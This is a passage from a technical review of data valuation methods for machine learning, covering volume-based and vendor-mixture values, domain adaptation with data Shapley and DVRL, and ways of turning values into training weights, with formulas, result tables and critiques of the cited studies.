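Such a card would make an odd reference set visible. It would not show whether the valuator had tried 100 rules and kept one, because a valuator who did so could still fill in the card truthfully. Publishing the method section before the valuation would solve this problem. Naggita and LaChance acknowledge that getting people to adopt the cards may be hard. They also consider leave-one-out and Shapley values unsuitable for payments, and suggest that it may be easier to set values in advance, without reference to any algorithm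 or score.

### Valuing data by its volume

Xu, Wu and colleagues propose a value that needs no reference set. They arrange the inputs in a matrix $X$, with one row per example and one column per feature, and compute its volume:

$$\text{Vol}(X) = \sqrt{\det(X^\top X)}$$

With two examples and two features, the volume is the area of the parallelogram that the two rows span. The examples $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have a volume of 1, while the near-copies $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.1)$ have a volume of 0.1. A dataset with more varied inputs therefore gets a higher value. When several owners contribute, the volume replaces $V(S)$ in the Shapley formula.

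Copying examples increases plain volume. For instance, adding three more copies of $(1, 0)$ to the first pair doubles its volume. To limit this effect, Xu, Wu and colleagues divide the input space into small cubes and replace the examples in each cube with a summary such as their average. They then multiply the volume by a factor that grows slightly with the number of examples per cube, up to a limit. With their suggested settings, unlimited copying raises the value by only about 10%.

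For linear regression with a single feature, fitting the model to the larger-volume half of a dataset provably always gives the lower squared error on the whole dataset. This can fail with more features. In simulations with up to ten features and 500 trials per setting, the larger-volume dataset had the lower error more than half the time, which is not a strong guarantee.

They also compared the resulting Shapley values with ones based on a reference set, using three datasets of Californian house prices, one of which had been copied up to 100 times. The cosine similarity between the two sets of values was at least 0.91, but this is weak evidence that they agree, because any two sets of three nearly equal shares have a cosine similarity close to 1. The correlations between the two sets of values ranged from −0.94 to 0.92.

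Instead of using a reference set, the volume method assumes that varied inputs are useful and that their labels are reliable. Volume ignores labels, so relabelling every melanoma as a mole would leave it unchanged. *OpenDataVal* (2023) cites earlier evidence that ignoring labels is often the main reason the method performs poorly in practice. Xu, Wu and colleagues consider this an advantage when labels are noisy, but they also show that the dataset with the smaller volume can be the better one, depending on the labels.

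They also exclude outliers from consideration, although outliers can dominate the volume. Adding the point $(10, 0)$ to the pair $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ multiplies the volume by about 10, while adding an ordinary point such as $(1, 0)$ multiplies it by 1.4. The most unusual images from a web search may be irrelevant.

*Data Valuation in the Absence of a Reliable Validation Set* still scores data by model performance but replaces the reference set with cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the data and tests on the rest. The values therefore depend on labels again, but as with any reference set from the same source as the training data, mistakes that occur throughout the source don't lower the value of the examples that contain them.

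### Using all the vendors' data as the reference

A buyer with several vendors to choose from can compare each one with the others. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Distribution Valuation*, assume that each vendor $i$ sells a mixture,

$$P_i = (1-\varepsilon_i)\,P^* + \varepsilon_i\,Q_i$$

where $P^*$ is the distribution the buyer wants, $Q_i$ is something else, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of unwanted data. Statisticians call this a Huber model. The vendor's value is minus the distance between $P_i$ and $P^*$. The distance, called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is the largest gap between the two distributions' averages over a certain class of functions, and the buyer can estimate it from samples. Under the Huber model it equals $\varepsilon_i\, d(P^*, Q_i)$, where $d$ stands for the MMD. A vendor's value thus falls in proportion to the share of unwanted data.

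Since the buyer doesn't have $P^*$, Xu, Wang and colleagues substitute a mixture of all the vendors' data in equal parts. They justify the equal parts with a game in which the buyer must pick one vendor as the reference and an adversary shuffles the vendors. Picking at random with equal probabilities is the best defence. (The proof is about picking a single vendor, so it motivates the equal mixture without showing that it is the best possible one.)

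To test the method, they contaminated one dataset with another to different degrees and trained a model on each vendor's data. The table gives the correlation between the value assigned to each vendor's data and the test performance of the model trained on it.

| Wanted data and contaminant | True reference set | Mixture of vendors |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, with CIFAR-100 | 0.763 | 0.564 |
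| Network intrusions, from two collections | 0.584 | 0.461 |
| House prices, California with King County | 0.896 | 0.767 |
| Census incomes, 2015 with 2017 | 0.843 | 0.769 |

Replacing the true reference set with the mixture weakens the results but leaves them useful. Class-wise Shapley values did far worse on the images, with their correlation falling from 0.889 to −0.874. CIFAR-100 has different classes from CIFAR-10, so part of the mixture had labels that didn't match any of the model's classes. Volume-based values performed poorly on the two regression tasks, which were predicting house prices and incomes.

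The assumption that replaces the reference set is that the mixture resembles what the buyer wants. Suppose that there are five vendors. One sells clean data, and the other four sell data that is 90% junk from the same source $Q$. The mixture is then 72% junk. When all the junk has one source, a vendor's distance from the mixture is $|\varepsilon_i - \bar\varepsilon|\, d(P^*, Q)$, where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average share of junk. In units of $d(P^*, Q)$, the distances are:

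| Vendor | Junk | Distance from the wanted data | Distance from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clean vendor | 0% | 0 | 0.72 |
| Each of the other four | 90% | 0.90 | 0.18 |

The clean vendor comes last. This could happen without collusion, but one seller could also cause it by registering under four names, since each name gets an equal share of the mixture.

The ranking can be wrong even without a bad majority. If three vendors' data is 0%, 10% and 20% junk, the middle vendor matches the mixture exactly and ranks first, while the clean vendor ties with the worst. The formula rewards typical data, so how well it works depends on how the junk is spread among the vendors.

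Xu, Wang and colleagues prove that using the mixture changes a vendor's value by at most $\bar\varepsilon\, d(P^*, Q)$ in such cases. With the five vendors, this limit is 0.72, and all five values are off by exactly that much. Under the researchers' rule, two vendors can be ranked only if their values differ by more than twice the limit, so these five would correctly be left unranked. But a buyer needs some idea of how much junk there is to apply the rule, and may not have one without a reference set.

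In *Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) drop the Huber model and give each vendor a probability based on how well a model trained on the vendor's data suits the buyer's task. They return to using a trusted reference set from the target distribution to measure this.

### Allowing for a shift nobody has seen

Sometimes a reference set exists, but it comes from the same source as the training data and the model will have to work elsewhere. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Eigen-Value*, add a correction for this to existing data values, using no data from the new setting. They start from an upper bound on the model's loss there:

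$$L_{\text{new}} \le L_{\text{old}} + \frac{\sqrt{d}\,\lambda_{\max} + \sqrt{d^2-d}}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix. They measure how much the training inputs vary in the directions where they vary most and least. The correction for an example is how much the fraction would grow without that example.

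Removing example $x$ from $n$ examples lowers each eigenvalue by about $(u^\top x)^2/n$, where $u$ is the corresponding unit eigenvector. An example therefore gains value if it adds variety in directions where the data varies least, and loses value if it does so where the data already varies most. The correction took less than a second for 2,000 examples, while an earlier method for unseen shifts took nearly 30 minutes.

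Choi, Kang and colleagues tested the values by removing the highest-valued half of the training data, training on the rest, and measuring accuracy on a different kind of data. Lower accuracy means the values were a better guide to which examples were useful. The table gives some of the results in per cent.

| Tested on | KNN-Shapley | With Eigen-Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of electronics | 60.92 | 47.92 |
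| Reviews of books | 65.55 | 55.85 |
| Photographs from SUN09 | 55.85 | 49.08 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 38.84 | 38.68 |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes | 18.03 | 17.97 |

The correction made a large difference for the reviews and almost none for corrupted images or sketches. The argument depends on the experiments because the bound is too loose to add much support. It applies to a normalised loss between 0 and 1, so any bound above 1 holds for every model. If every feature has a variance of 1, the eigenvalues average 1, so $\lambda_{\max}$ is at least 1 and $\lambda_{\min}$ at most 1. The fraction is then at least 2.8 with just two features, and in the hundreds with hundreds of features.

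Without a reference set from the new setting, the correction relies on two assumptions, that each feature varies as much there as in the training data and that the same input still gets the same label. Only the correlations between features may change. A second hospital might photograph the same kinds of patients with the same equipment but count borderline moles as melanomas. Because the correction uses only the inputs, it would be the same for a hospital that labels the borderline cases as moles, even though the training images that help one hospital would mislead the other.

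## Can the values adapt a model to a new kind of data?

Anyone who has labelled examples from the new setting can use them as the reference set. The values then measure how much each training example helps in that setting, even if the example itself came from elsewhere. Making a model trained on one kind of data (the source data) work on another kind (the target data) is called domain adaptation. Ghorbani and Zou use data Shapley values for it in four steps:

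1. Value every source example, scoring the models on labelled target examples.
2. Delete the source examples with negative values.
3. Train a new model on the rest, giving each example a weight in the loss according to its value.
4. Test the new model on other target examples, which played no part in the valuation.

They tried this on five tasks. The table compares the adapted model's accuracy, in per cent, with that of a model trained on all the source data, weighted equally.

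| Source data | Target data | What they trained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,155 web images of skin lesions | Expert images (HAM10000) | Last layer of an image network | 29.6 | 37.8 |
| Faces from LFW+A | Faces from PPB | Last layer of a face network | 84.1 | 91.5 |
| 5,000 veterinary notes from a university | Notes from a private practice | Last layer of a text network | 87.5 | 90.1 |
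| 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST | Digits from USPS | Logistic regression | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| Emails, spam or not | Text messages, spam or not | Naive Bayes classifier | 68.4 | 86.4 |

In their preprint, Ghorbani and Zou report only that accuracy improved for the digits and the spam. The accuracy figures come from a later comparison by Yoon, Arık and Pfister in *Data Valuation using Reinforcement Learning*.

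The lesion classifier got about 33 more of the 400 held-out expert pictures right, raising its accuracy to 37.8%. Guessing among seven equally common lesions would score 14%, so the model had learned something from the web images, but its accuracy is still far too low for a clinic. The web and expert sets were both balanced, so differences in class frequency can't explain the gain, which probably comes from giving less weight to mislabelled and irrelevant pictures.

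The veterinary task was to tag each note with the right disease codes, and the figures are averages over the ten most frequent diseases. The two institutions write their notes in different styles. (The preprint calls the 5,000 university notes the "target data", evidently by mistake.) The network had already been trained on more than 100,000 other notes from the same university, and Ghorbani and Zou froze all but its last layer, so the valuation could affect only that layer.

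The face experiment trained a model to classify people's sex. LFW+A is 21% female and 5% Black, while PPB represents each combination of sex and skin colour equally. Every LFW+A photograph with a negative value showed a man, and the most valuable 20% showed women. If the training sample was also 21% female, then at least 95% of the women's photographs outranked every man's. The values therefore separated the photographs almost entirely by sex, and much of the improvement may have come from balancing the two classes. Ghorbani and Zou did not try balancing them without valuation, by giving each woman's photograph 3.8 times the weight of each man's.

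The spam result needs a similar check. About 87% of the messages in the public SMS collection are legitimate. If the test messages had the same mix, a program that always answered "not spam" would be about as accurate as the adapted model, which scored 86.4%. If the test set were balanced instead, the improvement would be impressive.

### The cutoff at zero

Which examples have negative values depends partly on $V(\emptyset)$, the score of a model with no training data. Every example has a $1/n$ chance of being added first, so lowering $V(\emptyset)$ by $\delta$ raises every value by $\delta/n$. The order stays the same, but some values can change sign, so a rule that deletes the examples with negative values may then delete fewer of them.

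For the lesion images, suppose $V(D)$ is about 0.296 and the empty set scores 1/7, as a guess would. The average value is then about 0.00013. If the empty set scored zero instead, every value would rise by about 0.00012, nearly as much as the average. Images with slightly negative values would be kept instead of deleted because of a choice that doesn't affect the final model.

One way to avoid the problem is to try several cutoffs and compare the resulting models on labelled target data. This adds little computation, since each cutoff needs only one more training run.

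### Deletion without weights

Ghorbani and Zou report only the combined effect of steps 2 and 3. Wu and colleagues tested deletion alone on the digits. They took 1,000 source images from one collection, valued them on 1,000 target images from the other, and trained a logistic regression on only the source images with positive values. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, on another 1,000 target images.

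| Values used for deletion | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None (all source images) | 31.70 | 23.35 |
| KNN-Shapley | 47.00 | 29.80 |
| Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley | 44.90 | 29.55 |
| Leave-one-out | 29.40 | 23.53 |
| Leave-one-out with nearest neighbours | 37.40 | 24.50 |

In adapting from MNIST to USPS, deletion with Monte Carlo values added 13.2 points. In Ghorbani and Zou's version of the same task, deletion and weighting together added 8.3. I see no sign here that weighting was needed, though the comparison doesn't prove that it did harm, because the two experiments used different samples. The difference between the two Shapley methods is too small to mean much with 1,000 test images.

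Leave-one-out may have done badly in this comparison partly because it left too little training data. Many images probably have a leave-one-out value of exactly zero, and the rule of keeping only positive values deletes them all. The nearest-neighbour version also gives an image zero if it is never among the $K$ nearest to any reference image. A fairer comparison would delete the same number of images by each method and at random.

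A source with a high value also doesn't always need a high weight. *Acoustic Model Optimization over Multiple Data Sources* (2024) merged several speech recognition models, each fine-tuned on different data, and compared each model's Shapley value with its average weight in the merged model. Models with higher values generally had higher weights, but one model had a slightly higher value than another and a lower weight. This is unsurprising because a Shapley value averages a source's contribution over all possible combinations of sources, while the best weight depends on the other sources actually in the mix.

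### Whole corpora as sources

Adaptation often starts with choosing between whole datasets. Parvez and Chang (2021), in *Evaluating the Values of Sources in Transfer Learning*, treat each language or type of text as one player. Their method, SEAL-Shap, is truncated Monte Carlo Shapley with three changes to save time. It trains on a sample of each corpus, stores every score to reuse if the same combination recurs, and gives the empty set an artificially high score so that the first contribution in each order varies less. The last change lowers all the values equally, which preserves the ranking but makes the sign of a value meaningless. Parvez and Chang therefore tune the cutoff for selecting datasets on labelled target data.

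One task was to tag words with their parts of speech in 31 languages, with each language in turn as the target and the other 30 as sources. Ordinary truncated Monte Carlo would have taken an estimated 210 hours for Arabic alone. Sampling 3,300 sentences per language and storing the scores reduced this to 25 hours. Scoring each trained model on all 31 targets at once reduced the computation per target further.

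Parvez and Chang compared the selected sources with all the sources and with the same number picked at random. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Task | All sources | Random choice | SEAL-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word tagging across languages | 82.98 | 83.05 | 83.66 |
| Word tagging across types of text | 96.10 | 94.78 | 96.20 |
| Inference across languages | 67.56 | 67.77 | 68.07 |
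| Inference across types of text | 75.45 | 75.13 | 76.66 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 87.5 | 87.1 | 87.8 |

"Inference" here means judging whether one sentence follows from another. The gains over using every source are small, from 0.1 to 1.2 points. For the two cross-language tasks and the reviews, the averages leave out targets for which the method kept every source, so the average gain over all targets would be smaller. Most of the 1.2-point gain comes from a single two-way task, QNLI, where accuracy rose from 50.65% to 54.75%, only a little better than random guessing.

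English had the largest gain among the tagging targets, from 82.71% to 88.55%. But choosing the same number of languages at random gave 86.32%, so more than half of the gain could be achieved without valuation. A random control therefore matters when a study reports that deletion helped.

The values make linguistic sense. Germanic and Romance languages were the most valuable for English, and languages with a very different word order were less valuable. The pattern was roughly reversed for Hindi. However, Chinese was the most valuable source for inference in both English and French. The source texts in that task were machine translations from English, and Parvez and Chang suggest that the Chinese translation was better than the others.

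Valuing combinations of sources also has an advantage over testing each source alone. Both methods made the best single source easy to find. But when Parvez and Chang added the sources that ranked second and third when tested alone, accuracy fell in word tagging across languages and in sentiment analysis. The top three sources by Shapley value did better than the top one in every task they plotted.

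The study's most useful contribution may be its method for choosing sources when the target has no labelled data. Parvez and Chang treated each source language as the target in turn, computed the values of the others for it, and trained a ranking model to predict those values from features such as the distance between two languages and their shared vocabulary. For a new language, the model can rank the sources from these features alone. In word tagging, its top three sources did about as well as those chosen with labelled target data. Values computed for one target can also be used for a closely related one, since 29 source languages had almost identical values for Russian and Serbian.

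Two studies from 2026 also evaluate whole sources, but neither ranks them with Shapley values. Nguyen and Nguyen value sources by their usefulness for training the target model, using a labelled reference set from the target distribution. In one application, the sources are human annotators, and a small set of trusted labels is used to identify the reliable ones. *PAS* (2026) proposes a score for choosing a source dataset or a pretrained model before unsupervised adaptation, where the target examples have no labels. On four standard image benchmarks, the score correlated strongly with accuracy after adaptation and picked the best source in most cases. It evaluates each source separately, so unlike the Shapley value, it doesn't account for overlap between sources.

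### Learning the values during training

Yoon and colleagues argue that valuing the data before training the model wastes information, and their method, DVRL, does both together. A second network, the value estimator, outputs a probability of using each training example. DVRL trains this estimator by reinforcement learning, with the improvement on the reference set as the reward. It randomly selects examples with these probabilities, trains the main model on them, and measures the loss on the reference set. If the loss is below its recent average, DVRL updates the estimator to make similar selections more likely. Otherwise, it makes them less likely.

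DVRL scored higher than data Shapley on the three tasks it shares with Ghorbani and Zou's study, with 44.8% against 37.8% for the lesions, 47.2% against 39.1% for the USPS digits, and 90.3% against 86.4% for the text messages. DVRL is also much faster on large datasets. With 50,000 images and a deep network, it took under 12 hours on one graphics processor, including ordinary training, while data Shapley took more than a week with a much smaller network on simpler images.

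DVRL's lead is clear for lesions and digits, but it may be due more to how Ghorbani and Zou used the values than to the values themselves. Wu and colleagues started from a similar baseline and reached 47.0%, almost the same as DVRL, by deleting digits according to their KNN-Shapley values. In DVRL's own ablation tests, selecting examples at random with probabilities based on their values also worked better than using the values as weights. However, those tests measured how well DVRL found wrong labels, so they don't settle which method is better for adaptation.

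### Training on the target labels

All these methods except the ranking model and *PAS* need labelled target examples, and the more obvious way to use those is to train on them. Ghorbani and Zou had 400 expert lesion images for their valuation, about 57 of each type. They could have trained the last layer on those 400, on the web and expert images together, or on the web images first and then the expert images. Any of these takes a few training runs at most, while the valuation takes thousands. They report none of them for any of their five tasks, so their results show that the procedure is better than ignoring the target labels, but not that it is a good way to use them.

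The omission is more serious for the digits. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 labelled USPS images to value 1,000 MNIST training images. Their best adapted model got 47% of the USPS digits right, whereas a logistic regression trained on 1,000 handwritten digits usually gets more than 80% of other digits from the same collection right. Someone who had those 1,000 USPS images would do better to train on them alone.

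Parvez and Chang call their setting "zero-shot" because no model trains on the target. But for inference across types of text, they set aside 2,000 labelled target examples to value the sources and tune the cutoff. They don't report how well a model fine-tuned on those 2,000 examples would do. This criticism doesn't apply to the ranking model, which is for targets that have no labels to train on.

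| Study | Labelled target examples for valuation | Trained on them for comparison? | Deletion tested separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and Zou, lesions | 400 | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues, digits | 1,000 | No | Yes, deletion only |
| Parvez and Chang, inference across types of text | 2,000 | No | Yes, whole sources only |
| Yoon and colleagues, store sales | 1% of the data | No, but on a larger target set | No |

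One reasonable defence of valuation is that a few hundred examples might be enough to tell good training data from bad but too few to train a large network. Yoon and colleagues provide some evidence for this in a different experiment, where the training and test pictures came from the same collection but 40% of the training labels were wrong. In the "uniform" version the wrong labels were spread over all the classes, and in the "background" version they all named the same class. In this experiment the researchers did train on the clean reference set. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

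| Pictures and label noise | Clean reference examples | Reference set only | Noisy data only | Noisy data, then reference set | DVRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 1,000 | 46.64 | 67.97 | 78.66 | 89.02 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 1,000 | 9.94 | 50.66 | 54.52 | 66.56 |
| CIFAR-10, background | 100 | 15.90 | 59.54 | 82.82 | 88.07 |
| CIFAR-100, background | 1,000 | 8.06 | 37.82 | 54.23 | 60.77 |

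Training a deep network on the reference set alone worked very poorly, and DVRL beat every alternative. But training on the noisy data and then briefly on the reference set, without any valuation, gave between a quarter and four fifths of DVRL's improvement. Without this comparison, the whole gain would appear to come from the valuation.

The defence is weaker for the adaptation tasks. The noisy pictures were like the test pictures apart from the noise, so the networks could learn a lot from them, and those networks had millions of parameters to fit. In the lesion and digit tasks, the source data was a poor match and only a single layer had to be trained. Lu and colleagues' worst-case error bound for linear regression is also of the same order whether the reference set is used for training or for choosing data.

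In the 2020 version of DVRL, the value estimator receives an extra input, the gap between each training label and the prediction of a model trained on the reference set. Yoon and colleagues therefore had a model trained on the target labels in every experiment that used this input, so it is rather odd that they don't report its accuracy on the lesions, digits or text messages.

Their experiment on store sales comes closer to testing this. The task was to predict sales for one of the four types of store run by Rossmann, a German chain. They trained models on the other three types, on all four, or on the target type alone. The table gives the root mean squared percentage errors for one of their two models, boosted decision trees. An error of 0.10 means that predictions are typically off by about 10%.

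| Target store type | Other types, plain | Other types, DVRL | All types, DVRL | Target type only, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.237 | 0.211 | 0.159 | 0.145 |
| B | 0.772 | 0.361 | 0.142 | 0.088 |
| C | 0.208 | 0.155 | 0.150 | 0.119 |
| D | 0.192 | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.135 |

DVRL helped most where the mismatch was largest, and more than halved the error for type B. But training only on the target type gave the lowest error in every row, including with the neural network. This differs from the missing baseline, because the target-only model trained on 79% of that store type's records, while the reference set was only 1% of the data. The comparison with the fourth column is still fair to DVRL, because its pool of all four types included those same target records. DVRL could have reproduced the target-only model by giving the other three types zero weight, so it failed to find better weights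 that were available.

Yoon and colleagues also compared DVRL with two domain adaptation methods, ADDA and DANN, and found that DVRL had lower errors for all four store types. For type B, the neural network's error was 0.098 with DVRL, 0.119 with ADDA and 0.120 with DANN. Plain training on the target type gave an error of 0.068.

### What the source data lack

Even perfect weights have a limit. Write $z$ for an input together with its label, $p_S(z)$ for how often that pair occurs in the source data, and $p_T(z)$ for how often it occurs in the target data. The average loss on the target data splits into two parts:

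$$\sum_{z} p_T(z)\,\ell(z) = \sum_{z:\,p_S(z)>0} p_S(z)\,\frac{p_T(z)}{p_S(z)}\,\ell(z) \;+ \sum_{z:\,p_S(z)=0} p_T(z)\,\ell(z)$$

The first part is a weighted average over source examples, and the fraction inside it is the ideal weight. If the target has twice as many women's faces as the source, each woman's face in the source should count double. The second part covers pairs that never occur in the source, so no choice of weights can bring them into the training loss.

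Re-weighting the source data cannot make up for a missing class. If the web search had returned no pictures of one of the seven lesions, the classifier would never learn to predict it, and its accuracy on a balanced test set could not exceed six sevenths, or 86%. Different labelling rules cause a similar problem. If only the target hospital counts borderline moles as melanomas, no source example shows one with the right label. Deleting the source's borderline moles removes the mislabelled examples but doesn't supply correctly labelled ones.

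The digits show the problem at the level of single pixels. In a logistic regression, let $\theta_{cp}$ be the parameter that connects pixel $p$ to digit $c$. With weights $w_i$, the slope of the training loss in this parameter is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_{cp}} \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i = \sum_i w_i\,\big(P_c(x_i) - \mathbb{1}[y_i = c]\big)\,x_{ip}$$

where $P_c(x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to digit $c$, the indicator is 1 if $c$ is the correct digit and 0 otherwise, and $x_{ip}$ is the brightness of the pixel. MNIST digits have a blank margin, while USPS digits nearly fill the frame. If a pixel is blank in every source picture, then $x_{ip}$ is zero throughout, and so is the slope, whatever the weights. Training never learns what ink in that pixel means. Shrinking the USPS digits to leave the same margin might help more than any valuation.

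Models can get some unfamiliar examples right by generalising from familiar ones, especially if a pretrained network supplies the features, so the second part of the loss isn't always large. But data Shapley values don't measure it, since only examples already in the training set get values. The training-by-reference matrix gives a better indication. If a column sums to zero or less, the source data as a whole does not help with that target example. If most of those columns are for one lesion or one writing style, that is the kind of data to collect next, and the labelled reference examples of that kind are already available for training.

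## How are the values turned into training weights?

With a weight $w_i$ on each example's loss, training looks for

$$\hat\theta(w) = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

A weight of 2 has the same effect as including the example twice, and a weight of 0 removes it. Doubling every weight doesn't move the minimum of the weighted loss, but it doubles the steps of gradient descent and weakens any penalty on large parameters. Practitioners therefore usually scale the weights to average 1.

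Data Shapley values can't be used directly as training weights. Their average is the total improvement divided by $n$, which is tiny, and some are negative. A negative weight trains the model to get an example wrong, and because the logarithmic loss has no upper limit, training might never converge.

### Two conversions

Ghorbani and Zou delete the examples with negative values and weight the others by their "relative value". They don't print a formula, but the natural reading is

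$$w_i = n\,\frac{\max(\phi_i, 0)}{\sum_j \max(\phi_j, 0)}$$

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver use min-max scaling, which moves the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1 before setting the average to 1:

$$\phi_i' = \frac{\phi_i - \min \phi}{\max \phi - \min \phi}, \qquad w_i = n\,\frac{\phi_i'}{\sum_j \phi_j'}$$

The weights $w_i$ are also blended with equal weights, using $w_i' = (1-a) + a\,w_i$. At $a = 0$ there is no re-weighting, and at $a = 1$ the weights apply in full. The table shows four values converted to weights.

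| Value | Delete and scale | Min-max | Delete and scale, blended at $a = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.14 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2.29 | 2 |
| Effective number of examples | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

The last row is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. A weighted average of equally noisy measurements is about as reliable as a plain average of this many measurements. Deleting and scaling leaves the model relying on the equivalent of little more than one and a half examples out of four. Blending makes the model steadier, but it gives the harmful example half a normal weight.

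Min-max scaling gives a weight of 0.57 to the example with a value of zero, which may never have changed the score. It always gives the lowest-valued example a weight of zero, even if every value in the dataset is positive. Its advantage is that adding a constant to all the values doesn't change the weights. The weights therefore don't depend on the untrained model's score, which can determine which examples have negative values.

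The range cancels out of the min-max formula, and what remains is

$$w_i = 1 + \frac{\phi_i - \bar\phi}{\bar\phi - \min\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average value. One very bad example can therefore weaken the re-weighting of all the others. If the lowest value in the table were −1 instead of −0.1, the four weights would be 0, 1.18, 1.29 and 1.53. Large datasets tend to have more extreme minimums. With 700 values on a bell curve, the lowest would be about three standard deviations below the average, so the weights would have a standard deviation of only about a third.

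Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver print a slightly different formula, with the unscaled $\phi_i$ in the numerator and the scaled values in the denominator. It would turn the four values into weights of −0.23, 0, 0.23 and 0.69. Because one of these weights is negative and they don't average 1, the formula is almost certainly missing a prime. They repeat the error in the version published at a 2024 workshop. An earlier version, *FairShap* (2023), writes the blend with the values instead of the weights. Taken literally, that would give all the examples nearly equal weights until $a$ reached 1. For example, at $a = 0.9$, values of around 0.001 would give every example a weight of about 0.101.

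The results of re-weighting also depend on which kind of value is converted. Wang and Jia report that Banzhaf values worked better than Shapley, Beta Shapley or leave-one-out values when the model was trained with stochastic gradient descent. This fits their finding that Banzhaf rankings are less sensitive to noise between training runs.

### Why a value is not an optimal weight

No method of turning Shapley values into training weights is reliably right. A Shapley value is the average effect of including an example, taken over all subsets of the other examples, whereas the best weight for an example depends on the weights of the others in the full dataset.

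For example, a model might learn just one number, the weighted average of its training labels. Four training examples have the label 0 and one has the label 1. The target data is half zeros and half ones, so the best answer is 0.5. The score is minus the squared distance between the model's answer and 0.5. The untrained model answers 0, so its score is −0.25.

The example labelled 1 contributes nothing when it is added first, 0.25 after one zero, 0.222 after two, 0.188 after three and 0.16 after all four. Its data Shapley value is the average of these five contributions, 0.164. By the efficiency property, the values of all five examples must sum to the whole dataset's improvement in the score, which is 0.16, so each of the four zeros has a value of about −0.001.

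| Weights | Each zero | The one | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.09 |
| Delete and scale | 0 | 5 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Min-max | 0 | 5 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Best | 0.625 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both conversions delete all the zeros and leave a model no better than the untrained one. The first zero added to the one helps a lot, and any further zeros do slight harm. Each zero's value is an average over these cases and is slightly negative, even though the model needs the zeros as a group. Deleting a single zero and valuing the data again would avoid losing them all, since the other three would then have values of about +0.0075. The example is extreme, but the face experiment in Ghorbani and Zou's paper resembles it in that most of the photographs showed men, as did all the photographs with negative values.

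More generally, at the best weights no small change to any weight can improve the score, so every example with a positive weight has a marginal effect of zero. Here the best weights are 0.625 and 2.5, but the marginal effect is zero for both examples. Marginal effects can show whether to raise or lower a weight, but not how far to move it.

Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-then-Weight*, make a related point about scores that rate each example separately. They choose weights for fine-tuning language models by matching gradients, the directions in which examples push the parameters. Suppose that the reference set calls for a push of $(1, 1)$. Two training examples with pushes of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ each score 1 by the standard measure, the inner product with the reference push, and each should get a weight of 1. Two examples that both push $(1, 0)$ have the same scores,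 but together they should get a total weight of only 1. Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues therefore solve for all the weights at once:

$$\min_{w \ge 0} \Big\| g_{\text{ref}} - \sum_i w_i\, g_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of training example $i$, $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the average gradient of the reference examples, and $\lambda$ penalizes large weights. The criticism applies less strongly to Shapley values, because an example's value falls when it has near-copies. But Shapley values reflect redundancy averaged over subsets, not the redundancy that remains once the other weights are set.

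### Other ways to choose weights

Density-ratio weighting gives each kind of example a weight equal to its frequency in the target data divided by its frequency in the training data. It needs no score and no trained model. Kamiran and Calders have a simple version for fairness, which Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver use as a comparison. The target is a dataset with the same numbers of men, women, good credit risks and bad credit risks as the training data, but no link between sex and credit. Of the 1,000 people in the German credit data, 310 are women and 700 have good credit, so without a link 217 women would have good credit. The actual number is 201, so each of them gets a weight of 217/201, or 1.08. Women with bad credit get 0.85, men with good credit 0.97 and men with bad credit 1.08. Because everyone in a group gets the same weight, the method can't single out a mislabelled record. Finer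 groups would help, but their frequencies are harder to estimate, and for photographs it isn't obvious what the groups should be.

Influence functions start from the model trained on all the data and estimate the effect of slightly raising one example's weight:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{ref}}}{\partial w_i} = -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L_{\text{ref}}(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

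where $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the loss on the reference set and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. This is closer to what re-weighting needs than a Shapley value, because small subsets play no part in it. With the four zeros and the one, a little more weight on the one improves the score at a rate of 0.096, and a little more on a zero worsens it at a rate of 0.024. Both directions are right, but the rates hold only near equal weights. A method by Li and Liu puts the influences into a linear optimisation problem to find the weights, and according to Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver, nearly all of them come out as 0 or 1. That is what one would expect, since a linear problem assumes that an example's effect per unit of weight never changes, so it pays to push each weight to its limit. On the German data, the method's average results were the same as those without re-weighting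 to three decimal places. The formula also assumes a smooth, strongly convex loss, which deep networks don't have.

Meta re-weighting learns the weights and the model together. Wu, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Select Pivotal Samples for Meta Re-weighting*, write it as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell_j\big(\theta^*(w)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

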